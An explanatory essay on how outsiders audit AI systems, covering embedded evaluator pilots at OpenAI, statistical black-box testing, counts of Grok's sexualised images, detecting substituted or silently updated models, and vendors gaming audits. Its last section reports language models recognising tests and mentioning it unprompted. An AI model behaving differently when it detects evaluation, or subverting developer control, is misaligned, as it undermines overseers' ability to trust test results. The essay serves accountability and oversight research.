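OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not only because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This seems to me the most damaging restriction, because risks from unreleased models are a large part of the argument for embedding evaluators. The public won't see the full findings, but they go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will read them.

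OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If another employee approaches the evaluators, OpenAI must be involved before the conversation becomes substantive, as NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

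Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs, if it has the right ones, or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule has a fair purpose, since a casual remark may be wrong. But it also makes it risky for employees to raise problems their employer would rather not discuss.

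The assessors work under very different conditions from actual employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem to be allowed to speak to employees. She values these conversations because employees tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to employee-like access.

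OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce intends to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader access, but the two sides haven't settled the details.

OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that the company didn't mention Altman's pledge, which he considers much stronger. He seems right to be glad that the pilots are happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to host them, and to think that they fall short of what Altman promised.

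### The dispute over Apollo's access

Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disagreeing about what they had agreed. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give, and objected to what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision during ongoing talks. Faisal (2026) quotes both in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*.

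Outsiders can't settle who is right about the negotiations, but they can compare the alleged scope with the published plan. OpenAI had announced access to models and checkpoints in the plural, for the first of two stages. Apollo was to assess four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
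- their reasoning would give them away if they did

Records from part of one training run might provide some evidence about the first claim, but they can't establish the third, which concerns what models did after OpenAI's staff began using them. Nightingale similarly wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess.

OpenAI may offer more access later, since Chen used the phrase "initial access" and the talks were still going on in early December. But OpenAI's announcement had promised "selected" models and data, and OpenAI chooses which ones. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, so it knew it was accepting a compromise.

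### What the developer still controls

Access by invitation can let evaluators start work quickly, and their findings can influence public debate. METR's team was reading confidential transcripts about two weeks after the break-in, without a court order or a new law. In November, a METR report on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR.

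The main weakness of access granted by the developer is that the developer can withdraw it or never grant it again. Transluce can request more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also has to approve each Transluce employee who works on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but an independent body could also do them and would have no reason to prefer a lenient evaluator.

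Working inside the company may make it easier to tell whether it has supplied the right model. An embedded evaluator with access to checkpoints, source code and deployment records could compare them and might notice a mismatch that would be invisible through an API. But Transluce will work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, and will see the tests and documents that OpenAI has selected. METR got a fuller dataset in August because it noticed that the earlier one was incomplete and OpenAI was willing to fix it, but a company with something to hide could have refused.

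Developers have conceded the most on payment. Transluce and its staff take no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the workspace.

The evaluators have tried to compensate by securing the right to describe the limits on their access. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo Research calls such provisions "meta-transparency" rights and considers them an essential part of its agreement. These rights make a refusal more embarrassing for the company and protect readers from mistaking a narrow assessment for a broad one. Meinke's complaint shows that evaluators will sometimes speak up at some risk to their relationship with the company. But readers still can't learn what was in the missing records from a published list of refusals.

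Evaluators can also appeal. Under Transluce's agreement, a dispute goes first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can approach the committee directly if that isn't enough. The committee is independent of the executives, but it belongs to the foundation's board, so the whole process stays within OpenAI's own structure. Some proposals in the United States would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies by law. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and that the industry can host organisations like Apollo. That argument gets weaker each time a company reduces the access it gives these organisations.

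*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. It proposes that evaluators start with how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. A six-week pilot can't provide this coverage. The company knows when the evaluators will leave, and it could postpone a risky training run or a change to its monitoring until then.

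The city can't count on even this much, because the pledges came from frontier AI companies and the firm that sold the benefits system isn't one of them. Embedded evaluators might eventually tell the city something about the general-purpose model underlying the system, but they won't examine what the vendor built around it.

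## Testing a deployed system from the outside

The city can start checking its benefits system without an invitation from the vendor, because it already has an account. Its auditor can submit applications and record the results. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US government report, points out that researchers can try to break public-facing systems without special access, and that inputs and outputs may be enough to show unlawful discrimination. This gives the auditor only black-box access, but the vendor no longer picks the auditor or edits the findings. The vendor could still make the system respond differently to users it suspects are testers.

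### Ordinary accounts and invented users

The simplest method is to buy the product and use it. The auditor writes down the questions, and what will count as a failure, before seeing any answers. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor asks each question several times and saves every exchange with the date, the settings and any version number the service displays. Another AI model often grades the answers, and a person should then check a sample of its grades.

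The auditor can test for discrimination by submitting pairs of inputs that differ in one detail. Suppose the city's auditor submits 1,000 pairs of invented applications, identical except that one applicant is a citizen and the other isn't. The system treats both applicants alike in 960 pairs, flags only the non-citizen in 30, and flags only the citizen in 10. If citizenship made no difference, the 40 pairs with differing results should split about evenly, and chance would produce a split this lopsided less than once in 400 tries. An even split wouldn't rule out discrimination, though, because real non-citizens may also have foreign employers or gaps in their tax records, and the system could penalise them for those.

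Some services adapt to a user's location, age or earlier conversations, which an auditor with one new account would miss. The auditor can create several accounts that imitate different users, give each a scripted history, and ask the same question from all of them at about the same time. Two of the accounts should have identical histories, because any difference between their answers shows how much the service varies by chance. The results depend on how well the auditor has guessed what such users do, and invented accounts often break the service's terms.

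### What a clean run of tests rules out

Suppose the auditor runs *n* tests and the system passes them all. If it fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If an auditor runs n tests and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can rule out failure rates above roughly 0.1% at that confidence level. If a city uses the system to handle 50,000 applications a year, it could still get almost 50 of them wrong.

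This method usually misses rarer harms. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations, an auditor who runs 3,000 tests has about a 3% chance of seeing it. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would give the advice about 100 times daily. To rule out a higher rate, the auditor would need to run 300,000 tests without seeing such advice.

The bound also holds only for inputs like the ones the auditor tried. Suppose 1% of applicants are self-employed single parents, and the system wrongly flags 5% of them but nobody else. An auditor who tested 3,000 randomly chosen applications would have a 22% chance of seeing no errors. Testing 300 applications from self-employed single parents would reduce that chance to about one in five million. Targeted testing can therefore find the problem with far fewer applications, but the auditor has to suspect the right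 group.

Other mistakes make a clean run look better than it is. An auditor who rewords 30 questions 100 times each has fewer than 3,000 independent tests, perhaps closer to 30. If the grader misses half of all failures, the upper bound doubles to 0.2%. Because the vendor may update the system the following week, Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to keep estimating the risk of a violation for as long as the system is in use.

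### Counting Grok's images

When a service publishes its outputs, researchers can count real failures instead of trying to provoke them. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, which xAI owns. Users can reply to someone else's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to undress women and children.

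On 2 January 2026, Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering for content. Bouchaud then used one of Google's Gemini models to assess whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked, and whether they were in minimal attire such as underwear or a bikini. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports that the model found minimal attire in 53% of the images, and that a manual check of 100 images gave similar results.

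The margin of error from sampling is under one percentage point with 20,000 images, compared with about ten points with 100, so mistakes by Gemini are a bigger worry than the sample size. Bouchaud also says that the collection wasn't exhaustive and that the results don't generalise beyond it.

Others soon made larger counts. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, analysed a day of Grok's posts for Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). For *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), The New York Times got the total number of images from a company that collects posts on X and used two AI models to classify 525,000 of them. The article also reported a separate estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit.

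| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Oh | One day of posts in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| New York Times | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |

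The percentages differ partly because they are based on different definitions and dates. But they all show that Grok was making such images on a huge scale, which nobody could have established from individual complaints.

Gemini classified 2% of Bouchaud's images, or about 400, as showing someone who looked 18 or younger, but most of those people weren't in minimal attire. Bouchaud went through these images by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire.

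CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. It extrapolated this to about 23,000 among a total of 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that there were "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is a central estimate, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH also counted people in swimwear as sexualised, so some of the images may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

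These counts reached regulators within days. On 16 January California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop creating and distributing the images. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,000 images from the week between Christmas and New Year, more than half of which showed people in minimal clothing. It doesn't name the source, but the numbers match Bouchaud's. A week later 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) quotes a rate of 6,700 images an hour, which matches Oh's. The counts gave regulators a measure of scale that hadn't come from xAI, but they probably didn't start the official response, since French authorities had opened an investigation on 2 January, before Bouchaud published.

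Outsiders could also check whether the company's fixes worked. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that by 13 and 14 January, the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10%. But Grok's website and app still let people make sexual images in private. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok, found that most of the content was sexual, and passed suspected images of minors to French regulators. These conversations showed that the problem continued, but not how common it was among all private conversations.

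X's own risk assessments would have been a poor substitute for the outside counts. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual reports X had produced under EU law assessed Grok, and that X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". But a collection of images cannot show what xAI's staff knew or which safeguards they had considered. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok, and its investigation was still open in early December 2026.

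### Donated cases and the deployer's own records

The city's system doesn't publish its decisions, but the people affected can share theirs. Applicants could donate their decision letters, and chatbot users could donate exported conversations with other people's details removed. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, has been collecting sightings from the public to help find "nudify" apps on large platforms. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that X refused AlgorithmWatch's separate request for data.

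Donated cases are useful for discovering what can go wrong but much less so for estimating how often it does, because people with a grievance are more likely to submit them.

The city can learn more from its own records. Besides the applications and the resulting flags, it may have the system prompt, the documents the system retrieved, and a log of each query to the tax register. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, call this grey-box access, although it needn't include anything from inside the model. They consider it the most common kind of access for investigators, and the kind people most often have when they first detect an incident.

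In one hypothetical example, a financial advice firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can compare its logs with the prompts and retrieved documents to look for a planted instruction or a corrupted entry. Only the model's provider can check whether someone poisoned the training data. A regulator who sees only the harmful advice has to infer the cause from the system's behaviour, with much less confidence than the firm or the provider.

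If the city's system wrongly flags a family, staff should copy the logs, the database and the configuration before anything changes, and record the time and model version. They can hash the copies so they can show later that nobody altered them. They can then rerun the application, changing one component at a time. If the flag disappears once they correct an outdated regulation in the database, that regulation is the likely cause.

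A failure to reproduce an error doesn't show that the error never happened, because the model may respond differently on a second run by chance, or the vendor may have updated it without notice. Some of the best evidence is also lost quickly, because systems rarely save the full text that the model received, including retrieved documents and earlier messages, unless someone has set them up to do so. The city should start logging this text before it has a complaint to investigate. If the logs exist only on the vendor's servers, the city has to ask the vendor for them, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that there is no standard procedure for getting such evidence from a provider.

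Real decisions also give a biased picture of accuracy, because the city investigates the applications the system flags. It can see how many flags were false alarms, but it doesn't know how much fraud the system missed. To find out, it would have to check a random sample of unflagged applications. If it checked 300 and found no fraud, the 3/*n* rule would put the fraud rate among unflagged applications below about 1%.

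Even with good records, people may disagree about what counts as a failure. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positives (people wrongly predicted to reoffend) and argued that it discriminated against Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, calibration, because a given score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending in each group. Both findings can be true of the same data. The city should decide which errors matter most before its auditor opens the logs.

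### Models with published weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. An auditor can then get white-box access without asking anyone, and can repeat tests on a copy the developer can't change.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It ran the model on cloud processors it had chosen. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about as capable as leading US models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it closer to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

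The choice of tests accounts for much of the disagreement. DeepSeek's model scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91% on a public set of science questions, but they scored 44% and 60% on CAISI's unpublished test of translating software between programming languages. A developer can't train on questions it has never seen, so the unpublished test is harder to game. CAISI also committed to its set of tests in advance, so it is less likely to have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. But outsiders can't rerun an unpublished test, and CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI.

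Published weights let sceptics run other tests on the same model. CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and placed the model's cyber capabilities near those of Opus 4.6. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reached a similar conclusion on its own narrow cyber tasks.

These evaluations don't establish how the companies' hosted services behave. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and didn't query Z.ai's service. CAISI warns that tests of the service might give different results, especially on safeguards. It used a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to be serving that version to its users, but CAISI couldn't confirm this from the weights. Small choices in the setup also affected scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

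Safeguards depend even more on the setup. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of ten tasks to build software exploits, but that is a small sample. By the exact formula behind the 3/*n* rule, a model that refused 26% of such tasks would still have a 5% chance of refusing none of the ten. Z.ai could also block these requests with a filter on its hosted service. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing, so even a high refusal rate wouldn't show that the model is safe when other people run it.

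Developers still decide when to publish a model's weights. Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

If the city's vendor built its system on an open-weight model, the city's auditor could download that model and examine it in depth. The auditor would still lack the prompt, the cut-off score, and any adapter the vendor had trained, and would usually have to trust the vendor about which model it used.

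### Bans, lawsuits and the safe harbour

Companies can make outside testing risky for auditors. NTIA lists possible claims for breach of contract, copyright infringement and getting around terms of service, for example by scraping (automatically collecting data from a website). A company can also close an auditor's account, which prevents the auditor from repeating the tests. An auditor who sends hundreds of harmful requests may look just like someone planning to misuse the system. Gary Marcus and Reid Southen wrote in 2024 that the image generator Midjourney had banned Southen after he reported that it could closely reproduce stills from films.

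In the United States, researchers have also worried about prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and it was long unclear whether breaking a website's terms counted. The researchers in Sandvig v. Barr wanted to test hiring sites for discrimination by creating profiles for fictitious job seekers, which the sites' terms prohibited. In 2020 a federal court in Washington, DC, held that their plans weren't criminal, because breaking such terms isn't in itself a crime under the act, and therefore dismissed the case.

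That decision doesn't bind other courts. In Van Buren v. United States the following year, the Supreme Court also read the act narrowly, but it left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can do so. NTIA notes that these rulings haven't fully dispelled researchers' fears.

A company can sue even when no crime has occurred. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from X to research hate speech. A court dismissed the lawsuit, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026, when CCDH published its count of Grok's images. A small organisation may well decide that winning such a case isn't worth the cost.

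In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer a safe harbour to researchers who test their systems in good faith and report problems responsibly. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers or suspend their accounts. Some companies already protected researchers who looked for security flaws, but that protection might not cover a study of bias or harmful advice. An independent body could decide who gets the safe harbour, so that companies couldn't favour friendly researchers. Several commenters had also asked NTIA for a safe harbour.

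The proposal relied on voluntary promises, which a company can word narrowly or withdraw. Researchers also sought some legal protection through an exemption from the US ban on bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works. The Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, reasoning that the obstacles the researchers described came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027. For now, an outside tester's protection depends largely on the policy of the company whose system is being tested.

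## Checking that the audited model is the one in use

Suppose the city's auditor spends a month testing the benefits system and finds nothing wrong. The result is useful only if the system that scored the auditor's invented applications also scores everyone else's. There are four ways it might not:

- The vendor updates the system after the audit without telling anyone.
- The vendor, or a company that runs the model on its behalf, answers some requests with a cheaper model than the advertised one.
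- The vendor recognises the auditor's requests and gives them special treatment.
- The model recognises a test and behaves differently, even though the vendor has done nothing.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Asking a chatbot which model it is gives an auditor little evidence. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several models this question hundreds of times. The replies named at most the model's family and developer, never its exact size or version. A hidden instruction to claim to be Meta's LLaMA usually produced that answer.

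Comparing single answers doesn't work either. Cai and colleagues turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words, sent 100 queries to commercial services, and ran the same models on their own machines. The answers never matched exactly, probably because of small differences in hardware and software.

An auditor can instead compare how often each answer appears. This requires many reference answers to each prompt, either saved during the audit or generated by a trusted copy of the model. The auditor sends the same prompts to the live service many times, with the same settings, and tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

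Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function *k* that scores how similar two answers are. Let *x* and *x*′ be two answers from the reference, *y* and *y*′ two answers from the live service, and E the average over many such pairs. Then

MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

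If the reference and the service have the same distribution, a pair with one sample from each is on average as similar as a pair from one source, and the result is zero. With a suitable kernel, any difference between the distributions makes the result positive.

For a single yes-or-no question, the kernel can equal 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. If the reference answers yes 80% of the time and the live service 50%, two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two answers from the service match with probability 0.5, as does a pair with one answer from each. So MMD² = 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

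A real auditor has only a sample, and two samples from the same model will differ a little by chance. To allow for this, the auditor pools the answers, shuffles them into two random piles, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times. Suppose the reference gave eight yeses in ten answers and the service gave five. About 35% of shuffles would produce a difference at least that large, so the auditor has learned very little. If the reference gave 80 yeses in 100 answers and the service gave 50, fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 would produce a difference at least that large.

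Longer replies almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues measured similarity with a kernel that counts the positions where two replies have the same token (a word or part of a word). With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test typically detected a compressed or watermarked model 77% of the time.

### Cheaper substitutes

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one company's service for one of four Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could compare each endpoint with a reference, at less than a dollar per test. Eleven endpoints, from five of the nine companies, differed from the reference. Perplexity's endpoints differed in every test. On one measure, its version of a small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

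These results don't show that eleven endpoints were running a different model. A company might have compressed the weights to save money, added a watermark, or implemented a setting incorrectly. The paper discloses that one author, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and states that no tested company saw the results before publication.

A provider can make detection much harder by substituting only some of the replies. Cai and colleagues mixed replies from a compressed Llama model with replies from the original. When 20% came from the compressed model, the MMD test flagged a substitution about as often as it would for an honest provider.

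Honest providers also differ from one another, because they choose different settings and add their own default prompts. A test strict enough to catch a small substitution may therefore flag an honest provider. Researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies tried to distinguish substitutions from these ordinary differences in *API-TAIL* (2026). They calculated how improbable each reply was according to their own copy of the advertised model. A change of settings tends to make the whole batch of replies more or less probable, so they adjusted for that first. They then counted the replies that still looked very improbable, which another model might have written.

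The researchers tested the method on 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, and it raised a false alarm at most 7% of the time on each. They also simulated dishonest providers by replacing a tenth of the replies with another model's. With 200 requests, the method caught at least 69% of these providers in 13 of 16 set-ups. An adapted MMD test caught none in the set-ups where they tried it.

The method did worst when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, as served by its developer, which a provider might well choose. With typical user settings, it never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. An auditor also needs the advertised model's weights, which rules out most leading commercial models.

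An auditor can do better if the provider cooperates. *DiFR* (2025) proposes checking replies with a shared seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. The auditor runs the same prompt with the same seed on a trusted copy of the model and compares the two replies token by token, allowing for small numerical differences.

The city's vendor may not know which model it is using, especially if it bought access through a reseller. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, whose services researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these resellers. Eleven failed a check for a model's characteristic style of answering, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's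 own service and about 37% through the resellers.

The style check is probabilistic, so a match with another model doesn't prove that the reseller was using it. The three resellers aren't a random sample of the market. But a drop from 84% to 37% is a serious problem for users, whatever the cause.

### Silent updates

To detect model updates, an auditor has to keep testing after the audit ends, which is expensive if each test needs thousands of tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) cut the cost of checking one endpoint hourly to about 14 cents a year. They sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. Changing a model's weights almost always shifts these probabilities slightly.

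Over more than four months they monitored 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with published weights. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They asked four providers about some of the earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and the other two said they couldn't share details.

Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. The researchers looked for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied, so that the model's output varies between them even with the randomness turned down. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the same token appears every time.

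Researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. In one case the provider, Together AI, had announced in its public changelog that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. Anyone who had audited the original and missed the announcement would have been relying on results for a model no longer in use.

The city could do something similar by submitting a few hundred invented applications on the day of the audit, saving the scores, and resubmitting the same applications every month. If the system normally gives the same application the same score, even one changed score would warrant an explanation. The weights might have changed, but so might the prompt, the database of regulations or the tax register.

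This kind of monitoring compares a service's current answers with its earlier ones. An alarm in March doesn't show whether the February or March version is the right one, and the change may have been an improvement. If the vendor was already using a cheaper substitute when the auditor saved the first answers, the service could pass every later check. To find out which version is right, the auditor needs a reference from a trusted source. For open models, the auditor can use the published weights. For others, the vendor could deposit a copy in escrow at the time of the audit, or use hardware that signs a statement of what it is running.

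### Answers prepared for the auditor

A vendor can also change a few of the model's answers without changing the model, as the simulated developer did in Goyal and colleagues' manipulation experiment. Suppose the auditor submits 200 invented applications from citizens and 200 from non-citizens. The system would flag 20% of the citizens and 30% of the non-citizens, but the city's contract allows a gap of only five percentage points. The vendor could pass by removing the flags from ten non-citizens.

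*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a vendor must change at least (*d* − ε) × *n* answers to hide an excessive gap, where *d* is the true gap, ε is the permitted gap, and *n* is the number of members in the smaller group. Two changed answers out of 400 are enough to hide a gap that is one percentage point over the limit.

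They also describe a case that they attribute to a 2025 Reuters report. Meta runs a searchable library of the advertisements on its platforms, which Japanese regulators were using to look for scams. Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that the regulators searched for, ran the same searches itself, and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators' searches then made the platform appear to have fewer scam advertisements than it did.

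The auditor can set traps by including applications whose real results are already known, perhaps because a caseworker submitted them through the ordinary system last month. If the vendor changes ten of the 400 answers and can't tell which applications are traps, 20 traps give the auditor about a 40% chance of catching at least one change. With 100 traps the chance is over 90%.

Godinot and colleagues propose making the vendor score a much larger set of applications and commit to all the results before the auditor collects any. The auditor then retrieves only some of them, using a cryptographic technique that hides which ones. Because the vendor doesn't know which results will count, it has to change many more of them to be confident of passing, which makes it easier to catch. This works only if a regulator or a contract can require the vendor to take part.

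Without an outside source to compare with, the auditor may be unable to notice the manipulation. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) considers a company that provides a special interface for audits and knows both the queries and the fairness measure. The paper proves that an auditor who uses only this interface can't tell a fair company from one that falsifies its answers well enough to pass, and more queries don't help.

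Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose comparing the answers from the audit interface with those ordinary users receive. The two sets of records needn't match perfectly. In one simulation, the researchers had to guess people's gender from their names and were right 94.2% of the time. In 127 comparisons, the wrong guesses would cause about seven mismatches even if the company were honest, so the auditor has to look for clearly more than seven. The test detected manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor has to estimate the error rate independently, because a company that supplied the figure could inflate it to hide manipulation.

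Differences between interfaces are common and often have innocent explanations. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, reconstructed the feeds of two test accounts during election periods and looked up the same posts through TikTok's and Meta's research interfaces. The research data were systematically incomplete because the platforms had narrowed the scope, removed details and restricted use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations by AI systems, found that consumer and developer interfaces showed different sources. An auditor who tests only the developer interface can't assume that consumers see the same thing.

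The city can make this comparison by submitting some of the auditor's applications through ordinary caseworker accounts, mixed in with the day's real ones, and the rest through the vendor's audit interface. It also knows the outcomes of past fraud checks. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Godinot et al., 2025) studies when such knowledge can expose manipulated answers, and finds that it works only if the vendor doesn't know exactly what the auditor knows.

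### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

The Volkswagen scandal, which Vadlamani and colleagues cite, is an example of this comparison. US regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, running them through a fixed sequence of speeds. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, published measurements from three diesel cars. They had tested the cars in a laboratory and on ordinary roads, where portable equipment sampled the exhaust.

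Both Volkswagens in the study met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted up to 35 times the limit and the other up to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made it less likely that the equipment was faulty or that no diesel could meet the standard outside a laboratory.

The measurements showed that something was wrong but did not reveal the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator then found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted what it had done only after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next year's diesel cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars' software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to recognise a laboratory test. The software switched the emissions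 controls fully on during a test and reduced their effect at other times.

The researchers found the discrepancy between Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions without seeing any of the company's software. They needed to test the same cars in both settings with an instrument that Volkswagen didn't control. For an AI auditor, the vendor's audit interface is like the laboratory and an ordinary account is like the road. But the vendor also runs the system behind the ordinary account, and if it identifies the account as the auditor's, it can change the answers there too.

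### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Comparing the audited model with the live one wouldn't reveal it, because the two are identical.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Companies have since released more capable models, which can probably do better.

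A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, but some models mention it unprompted. Li and colleagues report, citing Anthropic, that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) recount in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether one frontier model was misaligned because the model so often mentioned being tested.

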